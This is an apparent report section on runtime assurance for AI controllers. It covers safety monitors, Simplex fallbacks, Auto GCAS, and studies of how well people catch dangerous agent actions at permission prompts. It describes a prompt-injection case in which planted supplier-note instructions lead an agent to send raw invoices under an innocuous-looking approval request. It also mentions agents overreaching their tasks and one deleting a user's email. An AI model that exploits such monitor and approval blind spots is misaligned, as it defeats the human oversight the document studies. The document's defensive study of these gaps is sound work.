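Power grids seem to have no published case with comparable numbers. The nearest parallel is a simulated grid of streets, where congestion can build up over many decisions, much as stress can on a power network. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RADICS*, trained an AI to control traffic lights with 500 cars an hour arriving from each of eight directions. Traffic averaged 6.23 m/s under the AI, compared with 5.61 under a fixed timer. They then cut the flow to 100 cars an hour from seven of the directions. Few engineers would have listed lighter traffic as a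 dangerous condition, but the AI's average fell to 3.42 m/s, while the timer's rose to 5.90.

The group added a monitor that handed control to the timer when the average speed fell below 4 m/s, which raised the AI's average during the light traffic to 4.66 m/s. They then added a simulation that ran every ten seconds and used recent traffic to predict the next 100 seconds. This detected the problem sooner and raised the average to 5.06 m/s. Over the whole run, the AI with both monitors averaged 5.94 m/s, compared with 5.65 m/s for the timer and 5.53 m/s for the unmonitored AI.

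This preliminary test used an admittedly undertrained network and a scenario chosen because the AI failed in it. The method also requires that no single decision can cause a complete failure. That may hold for small adjustments to a power grid, but not for a switching command that could start a blackout.

### Fewer false alarms or faster detection

A monitor that checks often needs a very low false-alarm rate. At ten checks a second, a rate of 1% gives six false alarms a minute. A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row, as the streaming monitor does. If errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. With 864,000 checks a day, that is about one false alarm a day. Waiting for two more checks delays detection by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres.

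Consecutive errors are usually not independent, because whatever caused the first is still there a tenth of a second later. Low sun or dirt on a lens, for example, affects many frames in a row. Suppose 1% of checks still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The day's 8,640 false alarms then come in about 864 runs, averaging ten checks each. Since 81% of the runs last at least three checks, the system would act on false alarms about 700 times a day instead of once.

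The delay can be longer than 0.2 seconds, because that figure assumes the monitor raises an alarm at every check once the danger begins. If it has only a 50% chance at each check, it takes two checks on average to get one alarm but 14 to get three in a row. Requiring three in a row then adds an average of 1.2 seconds, or 24 metres at the same speed.

An engineer can estimate the real false-alarm rate by counting runs of alarms in recordings of normal operation rather than multiplying probabilities. Requiring agreement between monitors that use different sensors can help more than requiring repeated alarms from one, because low sun affects a camera but not a GPS receiver. However, if either one misses the problem, there is no alarm. A mild first response, such as Collins's order to slow down, makes false alarms less disruptive, so the monitor can be set to react sooner.

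### Choosing the threshold

Engineers often set a novelty monitor's threshold by choosing what share of normal inputs to reject. If the runway monitor rejected the most extreme 1% at each end of each of its four ranges, it would reject at most 8% of images like those in its training data. But it rejected 19% of the uncorrupted test images, which showed 79 runways absent from the training set and included some images taken from outside the permitted approach path. Images of one runway are so alike that Dario and colleagues kept them together when they divided the training data. The 6,410 training images show only 22 runways, so they are closer to 22 examples than to 6,410 for predicting how the monitor will react to a new runway.

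A fair comparison between monitors also depends on the threshold, since any monitor can catch more errors by raising more alarms. Rotman and colleagues adjusted their two disagreement monitors to give the same video quality as the novelty monitor under familiar conditions, then compared all three under unfamiliar ones. All three monitors gave lower video quality under familiar conditions than Pensieve did alone.

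When limiting misses is the priority, engineers can set the threshold from examples of real danger. Suppose a monitor gives each case a danger score, and the threshold is the lowest score among n known dangerous cases. If a new dangerous case comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% therefore takes at least 19 dangerous examples. With fewer, the monitor would have to reject everything to meet the guarantee. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this technique, called conformal calibration, to checks on software agents.

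The guarantee is an average over future cases, and it fails if those cases differ from the examples, which is the situation a novelty monitor is meant to detect. Ray adds that blocking an action can change what the AI does next, so recordings made without the monitor may not predict its error rates in use. Monitors can also interfere with each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system alternates between them. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them as evidence about the system's behaviour accumulates. This suits a storage model better than an aircraft, where problems missed while the limits are loose could be fatal.

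### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In the runway study, the network made an error on 20.2% of the uncorrupted test images, and the three monitors together caught almost half of these errors. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The figures below are derived from the study's results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images with an error | Error rate among accepted images |
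|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Whether one of these images was unfamiliar or outside the operating conditions was almost unrelated to whether the network got it wrong. The monitor of internal values did better because its designers built it from the network's correct answers. It did much worse on corrupted images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and this monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors.

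These figures somewhat understate how well the monitor of operating conditions works. An engineer may want to reject every image from outside the approved approach path, even when the network is right, because nobody has shown that the network is reliable there. The group also defined errors strictly, so some of the errors were runways that the network had found but outlined imprecisely. The group still concludes that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

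A network can also fail on an ordinary image. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that a taxiing network sometimes mistook other runway markings for the centreline and steered the simulated aircraft into failure. These markings are normal, so a monitor that checks for unusual brightness or edges would be unlikely to reject the image. On some runways, a similar image caused no failure at night because the centreline lights helped the network find its position. A monitor trained on daytime images might therefore have rejected the safe night image and accepted the dangerous one.

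Some newer designs for taxiing aircraft allow for a limited error in the network's estimate instead of deciding whether an image is familiar. This is similar to the margin for sensor error in the car example. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) builds this allowance into a shield. *GUARDIAN* (2026) calculates all the positions the aircraft could be in if an attacker had altered the image slightly, then filters the steering command to account for all of them. In a simulated attack, this kept the aircraft within 10 metres of the centreline and took about 0.03 seconds per step, though the images were only 8 by 16 pixels. However, if a network mistakes another marking for the centreline, its error could be larger than the filter allows for.

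## Switching to a fallback controller in time

An alarm from a monitor prevents harm only if another controller can take over while recovery is still possible. The Simplex architecture provides that second controller, but its inventors began with the problem of upgrading a factory's control software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that rejected an improvement its own researchers had demonstrated. The last attempt to change the control code had shut down the whole process, and the line manager did not want to risk another.

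The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues point out that this method fails when engineers upgrade the software. If they upgrade one copy of three, the other two outvote it even if it is better. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty copies outvote the old one. Simplex allows the controllers' outputs to differ and checks only whether the plant stays within its limits. To demonstrate it, the group had a computer balance a pole and invited spectators to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process for making semiconductors.

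In later versions, an AI controller replaces the untested upgrade. A decision module chooses between it and the verified fallback, using a rule from *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). In every control cycle, the module predicts the state that the AI's next command would produce. If the fallback could still keep the system within its limits from that state, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over at once from the present state, which passed the same check one cycle earlier. As long as the predictions are accurate, the system never enters a state from which the fallback would fail.

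The decision module can simulate one step if the outcome of a command is certain, or calculate every state the system might reach if it is not. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies the second method to vehicles. Its decision module switches to the fallback controller when the positions the vehicle could reach overlap an obstacle or the positions another vehicle could reach.

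### Allowing for delay

The car from the earlier examples, travelling at 20 m/s with 6 m/s² of braking, needs 33.3 metres to stop. If the fallback takes half a second to detect the danger, take control and apply the brakes, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow, so the decision module has to switch at 43.3 metres.

That figure assumes the car holds its speed during the delay, but an AI controller that has just failed may do something worse. If it can accelerate at a during a delay of τ, the switching distance is

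vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b),

where v is the speed at the start and b is the braking deceleration. With an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car covers 10.4 metres in the half second and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 38.5 metres to stop, for a total of 48.9. A decision module that ignored the delay and switched at 33.3 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s if it had held its speed, or 14 m/s if it had accelerated.

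To use this formula, the designer needs an upper limit on the delay, because an average would leave the slowest cases unprotected. Sha and colleagues give a limit for a version with three computers, in which two watch the one in control. Once a fault is detectable, the two watching computers replace the faulty one within two sampling periods. With a sample every 0.1 seconds, the delay is at most 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels up to 4 metres.

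Neural networks make such limits harder to guarantee, because the software and graphics processors that run them have highly variable delays. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore divide one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in one part under an ordinary operating system, while the monitor and the fallback run in the other under a system that can meet strict deadlines. If the neural network's command arrives late, the fallback takes over, and an attacker who breaks into the neural network's part cannot alter the fallback. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

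The fallback must also suit the machine's current condition. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a system responds, so a fallback designed for the undamaged system may no longer work. If brake damage weakened the car's braking as much as the wet road did in the earlier example, switching at 48.9 metres would be too late.

### Checking a stored plan instead of trusting the fallback

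A fallback controller for a complicated machine is hard to verify in advance. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex avoids this by checking one specific recovery plan at a time. In each cycle, the AI proposes a command, and an unverified planner adds further commands to bring the system to a state it can maintain indefinitely. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan stays within every limit, the module sends the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise, it discards the plan and sends the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

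Suppose the car is 60 metres from the obstacle, the decision module checks once a second, and the AI proposes to hold its speed. The planner adds full braking after the first second. The car would travel 20 metres before braking and 33.3 metres while braking, a total of 53.3 metres, so the module accepts the plan and stores the braking. A second later the obstacle is 40 metres away, and the AI again proposes to hold its speed. The new plan would also need 53.3 metres, so the module rejects it and carries out the stored braking, which stops the car 6.7 metres from the obstacle.

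Black-Box Simplex only accepts or rejects a plan, whereas a predictive filter searches for the nearest safe command. The plan can therefore come from any program, including a neural network. The system stays safe even if the planner crashes or never returns a plan, because it has already stored a checked one. The safety proof requires an accurate model and a safe initial plan. It would also hold for a useless decision module that rejected everything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that a good AI controller keeps full control if the planner and the checks are perfect.

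One test of Black-Box Simplex simulated groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. When those networks controlled three aircraft directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with its separation limit set at 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks alone forced the aircraft into wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex.

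With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. Half a foot above the 1,500-foot minimum is enough in a simulation that matches the model, but real aircraft would need a larger margin for error. Computing speed is also a problem. The laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, and the module chose a plan every two seconds, so a single processor could look only about seven seconds ahead for all 15 aircraft before each decision. If a check runs out of time, the aircraft follow the stored plan, which keeps them safe but takes control away from the AI.

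### Returning control to the AI

In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until a person re-enabled it. This rule suits a faulty software upgrade, but a delivery robot that braked once for a bad command would be stuck until someone re-enabled the AI. Black-Box Simplex hands control back as soon as the AI's next plan passes the check. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, adds a stricter condition for handing control back.

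Without a stricter condition, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. The fallback slows the car, the shorter stopping distance clears the alarm, the AI resumes and accelerates, and the alarm returns. The passengers feel a series of jolts. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable.

The usual way to prevent rapid switching between controllers is to set two separate thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. In a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, Phan and colleagues switched to the fallback if the next command would leave too little room to stop. At full speed, the threshold was 0.41 metres from an obstacle, made up of 0.20 metres for braking, 0.20 for clearance and 0.01 for gaps between the sensors. The AI regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. Even at top speed, the rover needed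 five control steps to cover the extra 0.40 metres, so the AI could not trigger another switch straight away.

Distance from the threshold is a crude measure, because an AI controller far from an obstacle may still be about to drive at it. For a simulated artificial pancreas, which supplies insulin to a patient with diabetes, the group instead predicted what the AI would do if it regained control. The decision module returned control only if the prediction contained no further switch within a set time. A designer can also blend the two controllers' commands during the handover to avoid a sudden jump, or wait for the incoming controller to settle. For upgrades, Sha and colleagues ran the new program alongside the old one and switched to it only when its output had stabilised.

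An AI controller that regains control may repeat its mistake, so Neural Simplex retrains the network while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing commands, software simulates their effects, and unrecoverable ones receive a large penalty. Of 10,000 rover runs, 456 triggered a switch to the fallback. Phan and colleagues compared the original and retrained networks without the fallback, running both from the same 1,000 starting positions. Retraining reduced the number of runs containing an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Training and testing used the same arrangement of obstacles, so the results are little evidence of improvement in unfamiliar places.

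The results also give a rough estimate of how much time the rover loses by switching. In the 456 affected runs, the fallback was in control for an average of about 16 seconds, while an average run by the original network lasted 14 seconds. The fallback stopped the rover, turned it to a random safe heading and moved it until it had enough room, which kept it safe but did not help it reach its target.

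### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, has the best operational record of any automatic switch described here. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it overrides the controller, in this case a human pilot, performs a preset roll and 5 g pull-up, and then returns control to the pilot.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g above the Arizona desert in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

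According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system's designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. A system that pulled the aircraft up during an attack run would spoil the mission and give pilots a reason to turn it off.

The designers therefore needed to know how close to the ground pilots deliberately fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that test pilots flew at the ground from many angles and did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A competent pilot would have pulled up by then, so the pilot of an aircraft that is still descending is probably unconscious or disoriented.

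The switch is accurate because of that gap, which comes from human caution. An AI pilot trained to fly as low as the rules allow might routinely come within half a second of the ground. The same settings would then interrupt it constantly or leave it no margin for its own errors. Engineers adapting Auto GCAS for an AI pilot would have to repeat the measurements with that pilot, and again after each retraining that changed how it flew.

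Shapiro reports that tests ending in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* gives more than 2,000 recoveries for the 2010 project, and neither account explains the difference. If the 1,670 recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate would very likely be below 1 in 550. This rate excludes dives in which the system should have activated but did not, because they would not appear in a count of recoveries.

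In the latest official US count, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both pilot counts already exceed the 10 lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force expected the system to save over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet.

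Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin credits it with one. In one disputed case, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The F-16 cases are easier to judge, partly because Lockheed Martin has the data to analyse them. Even if a few of those were doubtful, the record would still be strong evidence that a late, simple manoeuvre can work in service.

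### What fallbacks cost in different fields

| System | Typical fallback | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop, or pull over and stop | Ends the trip and may block traffic |
| Drone | Land at the nearest emergency site | Ends the flight |
| Aircraft that cannot stop | Fly in circles that do not cross | Uses fuel while a person decides what to do |
| Power grid | Disconnect some customers, or return to fixed settings | Lost supply, or less efficient operation |
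| Traffic lights | Fixed timer | 10% lower average speed in normal traffic |
| Video streaming | Standard rule based on the buffer | Lower picture quality in familiar conditions |

In computing and networks, the fallback is usually a rule that engineers used before they had the AI. It can run indefinitely, and switching to it unnecessarily reduces performance somewhat but endangers nobody. The traffic-light experiment by Wheatman and colleagues is unusual because it measured both the loss from an unnecessary switch and the gain from a necessary one. Switching from the AI to the timer would lower average speed by 0.62 m/s in normal traffic and raise it by 2.48 m/s in light traffic, where the AI failed. The gain is four times the loss, so an operator who cared only about average speed should switch whenever the chance that the AI is failing exceeds 20%.

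An operator cannot set a threshold that low when the fallback itself does serious harm, as load shedding does on a power grid. Most power-station generators turn in step with the grid's frequency (50 or 60 cycles a second). If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and if they slow too much, they disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. Load-shedding relays prevent this by deliberately blacking out groups of customers when the frequency falls to preset levels, until supply and demand balance. The relays act within a fraction of a second, without instructions from an AI controller or a control room.

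A grid operator therefore wants a milder fallback that acts first. If an AI system changes the settings of generators and batteries, a conventional controller can take over those settings long before any customer loses power. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with several kinds of energy source. The microgrid stayed within its specified limits even when an attacker altered the inputs to the neural network controlling it. The decision module switched to the conventional controller only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, so the neural network kept control for most of the time that it was safe to do so. A microgrid is much simpler than a national grid, where a conventional controller would have to manage thousands of generators and lines.

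### When the fallback does the damage

A minimal-risk condition is a state in which a failed vehicle can wait without much danger, and a minimal-risk manoeuvre is the movement that gets it there. For a robotaxi, the manoeuvre is usually to leave the traffic lane and stop. A crash in San Francisco showed that such a manoeuvre can injure someone.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres and reaching roughly 7 miles an hour. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise explained in a recall notice that its software had classified the crash as a side impact and tried to move the car out of traffic. The recall changed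 the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision.

The car correctly detected a collision but chose the wrong fallback. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but with a person under the car, only staying in place was safe. A decision module that checked the pull-over as strictly as it checks an AI's command would have required evidence that the space under and around the car was clear. If the sensors could not provide it, the car should have stayed where it was and called for help.

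Stopping can also be the wrong choice. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a car that stops in a narrow street may hold up an ambulance. A stop that is safe for one car can cause trouble when many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did at dark traffic lights during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. Testing one vehicle would not reveal this problem, because the harm depends on how many others are reacting to the same event.

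Fallbacks on connected systems can also trigger each other. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid lost a gas power station and an offshore wind farm within moments of a lightning strike. Relays cut off about a million customers, which stopped the fall in frequency, and network companies reconnected them within an hour. But the low frequency had also made some trains shut down to protect their equipment. Drivers could not restart many of them, so passengers had to wait for a technician to reach each train. As in the original Simplex, the trains' protection stayed on until a person reset it, which was much harder with dozens of trains stranded at once.

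### When no condition is safe

If a designer cannot find a state in which the system can wait indefinitely, one option is a fallback that keeps it safe for a limited time. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fast aircraft could fly in non-crossing circles until a person intervenes. This is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the designer has to establish that somebody will respond before it runs out.

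Designers can sometimes keep the AI out of situations that have no good exit. For example, a car can wait before a railway crossing until there is room on the far side, so that it never has to stop on the tracks. In Black-Box Simplex, the designer could add this rule to the definition of a safe plan. A plan that ended on the crossing would then fail the check, and the car would not start to cross. The rule depends on the car's map or cameras identifying the crossing, and it makes the car wait in places where a human driver might go.

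The artificial pancreas has an even weaker fallback. It cannot remove insulin from the patient's body, so after an excessive dose it can only turn off the pump. The decision module therefore has to reject the dose before the pump delivers it. Phan and colleagues define a state as recoverable if turning off the pump then keeps the patient's blood sugar from falling too low. They do not require the fallback to prevent high blood sugar, which a patient with type 1 diabetes would eventually develop without insulin. The fallback is safe only for a while, so the AI, a conventional controller or a person has to resume treatment in time.

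A designer can also provide several fallbacks and have the system choose the best one available. A car might pull off the road if there is a clear shoulder, stop in its lane if there is not, and continue slowly in a tunnel. Each fallback covers a situation that the others handle badly. But the decision module then has to recognise shoulders, tunnels and people under the car, often with the same sensors and learned perception that may have caused the failure. A single crude manoeuvre such as Auto GCAS's roll and pull-up needs much less information, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly.

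## Requiring a person's approval or supervision

Some fallbacks, such as flying in circles, only keep a system safe until a person acts. People can also be involved before anything goes wrong, by approving the AI controller's actions or watching it work.

Approving an action, monitoring a system and taking over control require different things from a person. At an approval gate, the system waits, so the person has some time but must understand what the action would do and whether it fits the task. Someone monitoring a running system must notice problems without being prompted, which requires continuous attention, knowledge of what normal operation looks like, and a way to stop the system before harm is done. Someone taking over must control the system directly, often within seconds and after a long period of inactivity.

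In the earlier car example, an automatic fallback with a half-second delay had to act 43.3 metres from the obstacle. A driver would need much more warning. If the driver takes five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 100 metres before it begins to slow and another 33.3 while braking, so the alarm has to come 133.3 metres before the obstacle. Even that may not be enough, because a driver who has fallen asleep could take far longer than five seconds.

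A remote operator faces a further delay in communication. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies that run self-driving vehicles. Their remote staff generally give guidance and leave the steering to the car, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Motional reported that information takes 0.3 seconds to travel from the car to the operator and 0.08 seconds to travel back. Even if the operator reacts instantly, a car going 20 m/s (about 45 miles an hour) moves 7.6 metres before the response reaches it, compared with 1.7 metres at 10 miles an hour.

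### How often people catch a dangerous request

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of permission prompts in Claude Code. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

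Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a real project, but they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers blocked, so the study compares misses but not false alarms. The fall from 17% to 5% also reflects different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would miss more than half.

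People may miss a dangerous action because the approval prompt leaves out what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

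The group recruited 80 volunteers and gave 20 of them each of four approval screens. Every participant judged six safe and six dangerous requests.

| What the screen showed | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
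| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer has to decide whether sending it would break the user's instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the last screen reduced dangerous approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests with either screen. The statements were also always correct in this experiment, but the software that would have to produce them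 detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would get no useful warning about the rest.

### Rules that people write for themselves

A user could also set rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only ten that a model had picked out, including all seven that overreached. A third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

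| | Approve every action | Model selects the prompts | Users write rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The adjusted difference between the users' rules and approving every action was 20.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The difference between the users' rules and the model-selected prompts was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

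The rules did little to settle decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, while people who had to decide on every action approved only 40.3% of the same kinds of action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that the third group let through, a person explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

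Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. But even without that action, the approval rates were about 61% for the rule writers and 32% for those asked to approve every action. Participants' rules also sent back to them 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of these.

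Yan can't say why the rule writers approved more, because the groups differed in several ways at once and the rule writers saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel that they had already made the important decision. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much they had blocked. The study lasted about 11 minutes per person, with no real money or data at stake. Yan added more people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

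People caught a larger share of dangerous actions in the studies where such actions were more common. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and blocked 13.6% of these commands. In Yan's study, seven of 18 actions were overreaching, and people who saw every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were dangerous, and reviewers blocked 45% of those with the plainest screen and 76% with the best. The tasks and participants also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of rarity, but it suggests that experiments with many dangerous requests will overestimate how well people catch rare ones.

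None of these participants was a grid dispatcher or a network engineer. A dispatcher's training, knowledge of the grid and responsibility for the result should help. But if an AI adviser is almost always right, the dispatcher is in much the same position as a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands. The dispatcher may also have less time to check, since the dispatch adviser GAIA sometimes gave the right recommendation late. Confirming a translation in LUMI is easier because the person only has to check the wording, not every effect on the network.

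### What approval rates in use can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone does not show that they are careless, because if one action in a thousand were harmful, as in the earlier example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Testing whether people notice danger requires planting dangerous requests or reviewing their approvals afterwards.

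Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, and evidently read plans more critically than single commands. But a developer may reject a plan because it is slow, ugly or based on a misunderstanding, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans users catch. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. That figure may include both sessions run inside a sandbox, where this is reasonable, and sessions that give an agent free access to a developer's machine.

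For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) held 18 interviews with software practitioners and surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If so, an average approval rate doesn't show how closely they check the few requests that matter most. These answers are self-reported, though, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

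Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is more useful to an operator than an approval rate. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. A model graded the harm, and the percentages do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use because they cover only flagged sessions.

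In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. But agents can be hard to watch, and one interviewee said it was impossible to see what an agent's subagents were doing. Stop commands can also fail, as they did for the safety researcher whose agent deleted her email.

### A wrong answer to a cautious car

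Human approval can also override an AI controller's caution. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Without that answer, the car would have stayed stopped. Nobody was hurt.

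The following month, Waymo told Senator Markey's office that its driving system can reject a remote assistant's suggestion, but in this case it had not. A designer could require the car's sensors to confirm the assistant's answer before the car moves. That would prevent some errors of this kind, but it would also leave the car stuck whenever the sensors were wrong and the assistant was right, which is the situation remote assistance is meant to resolve.

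### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

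The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The cars were designed to wait for a reply, so some stayed at intersections and added to congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

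The rest required people to collect the cars. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such cases. It reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that number matches Waymo's count of stops and is nearly twice the number of cars in the area. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The same event had overloaded both the staff who responded to the cars and those who took the city's calls.

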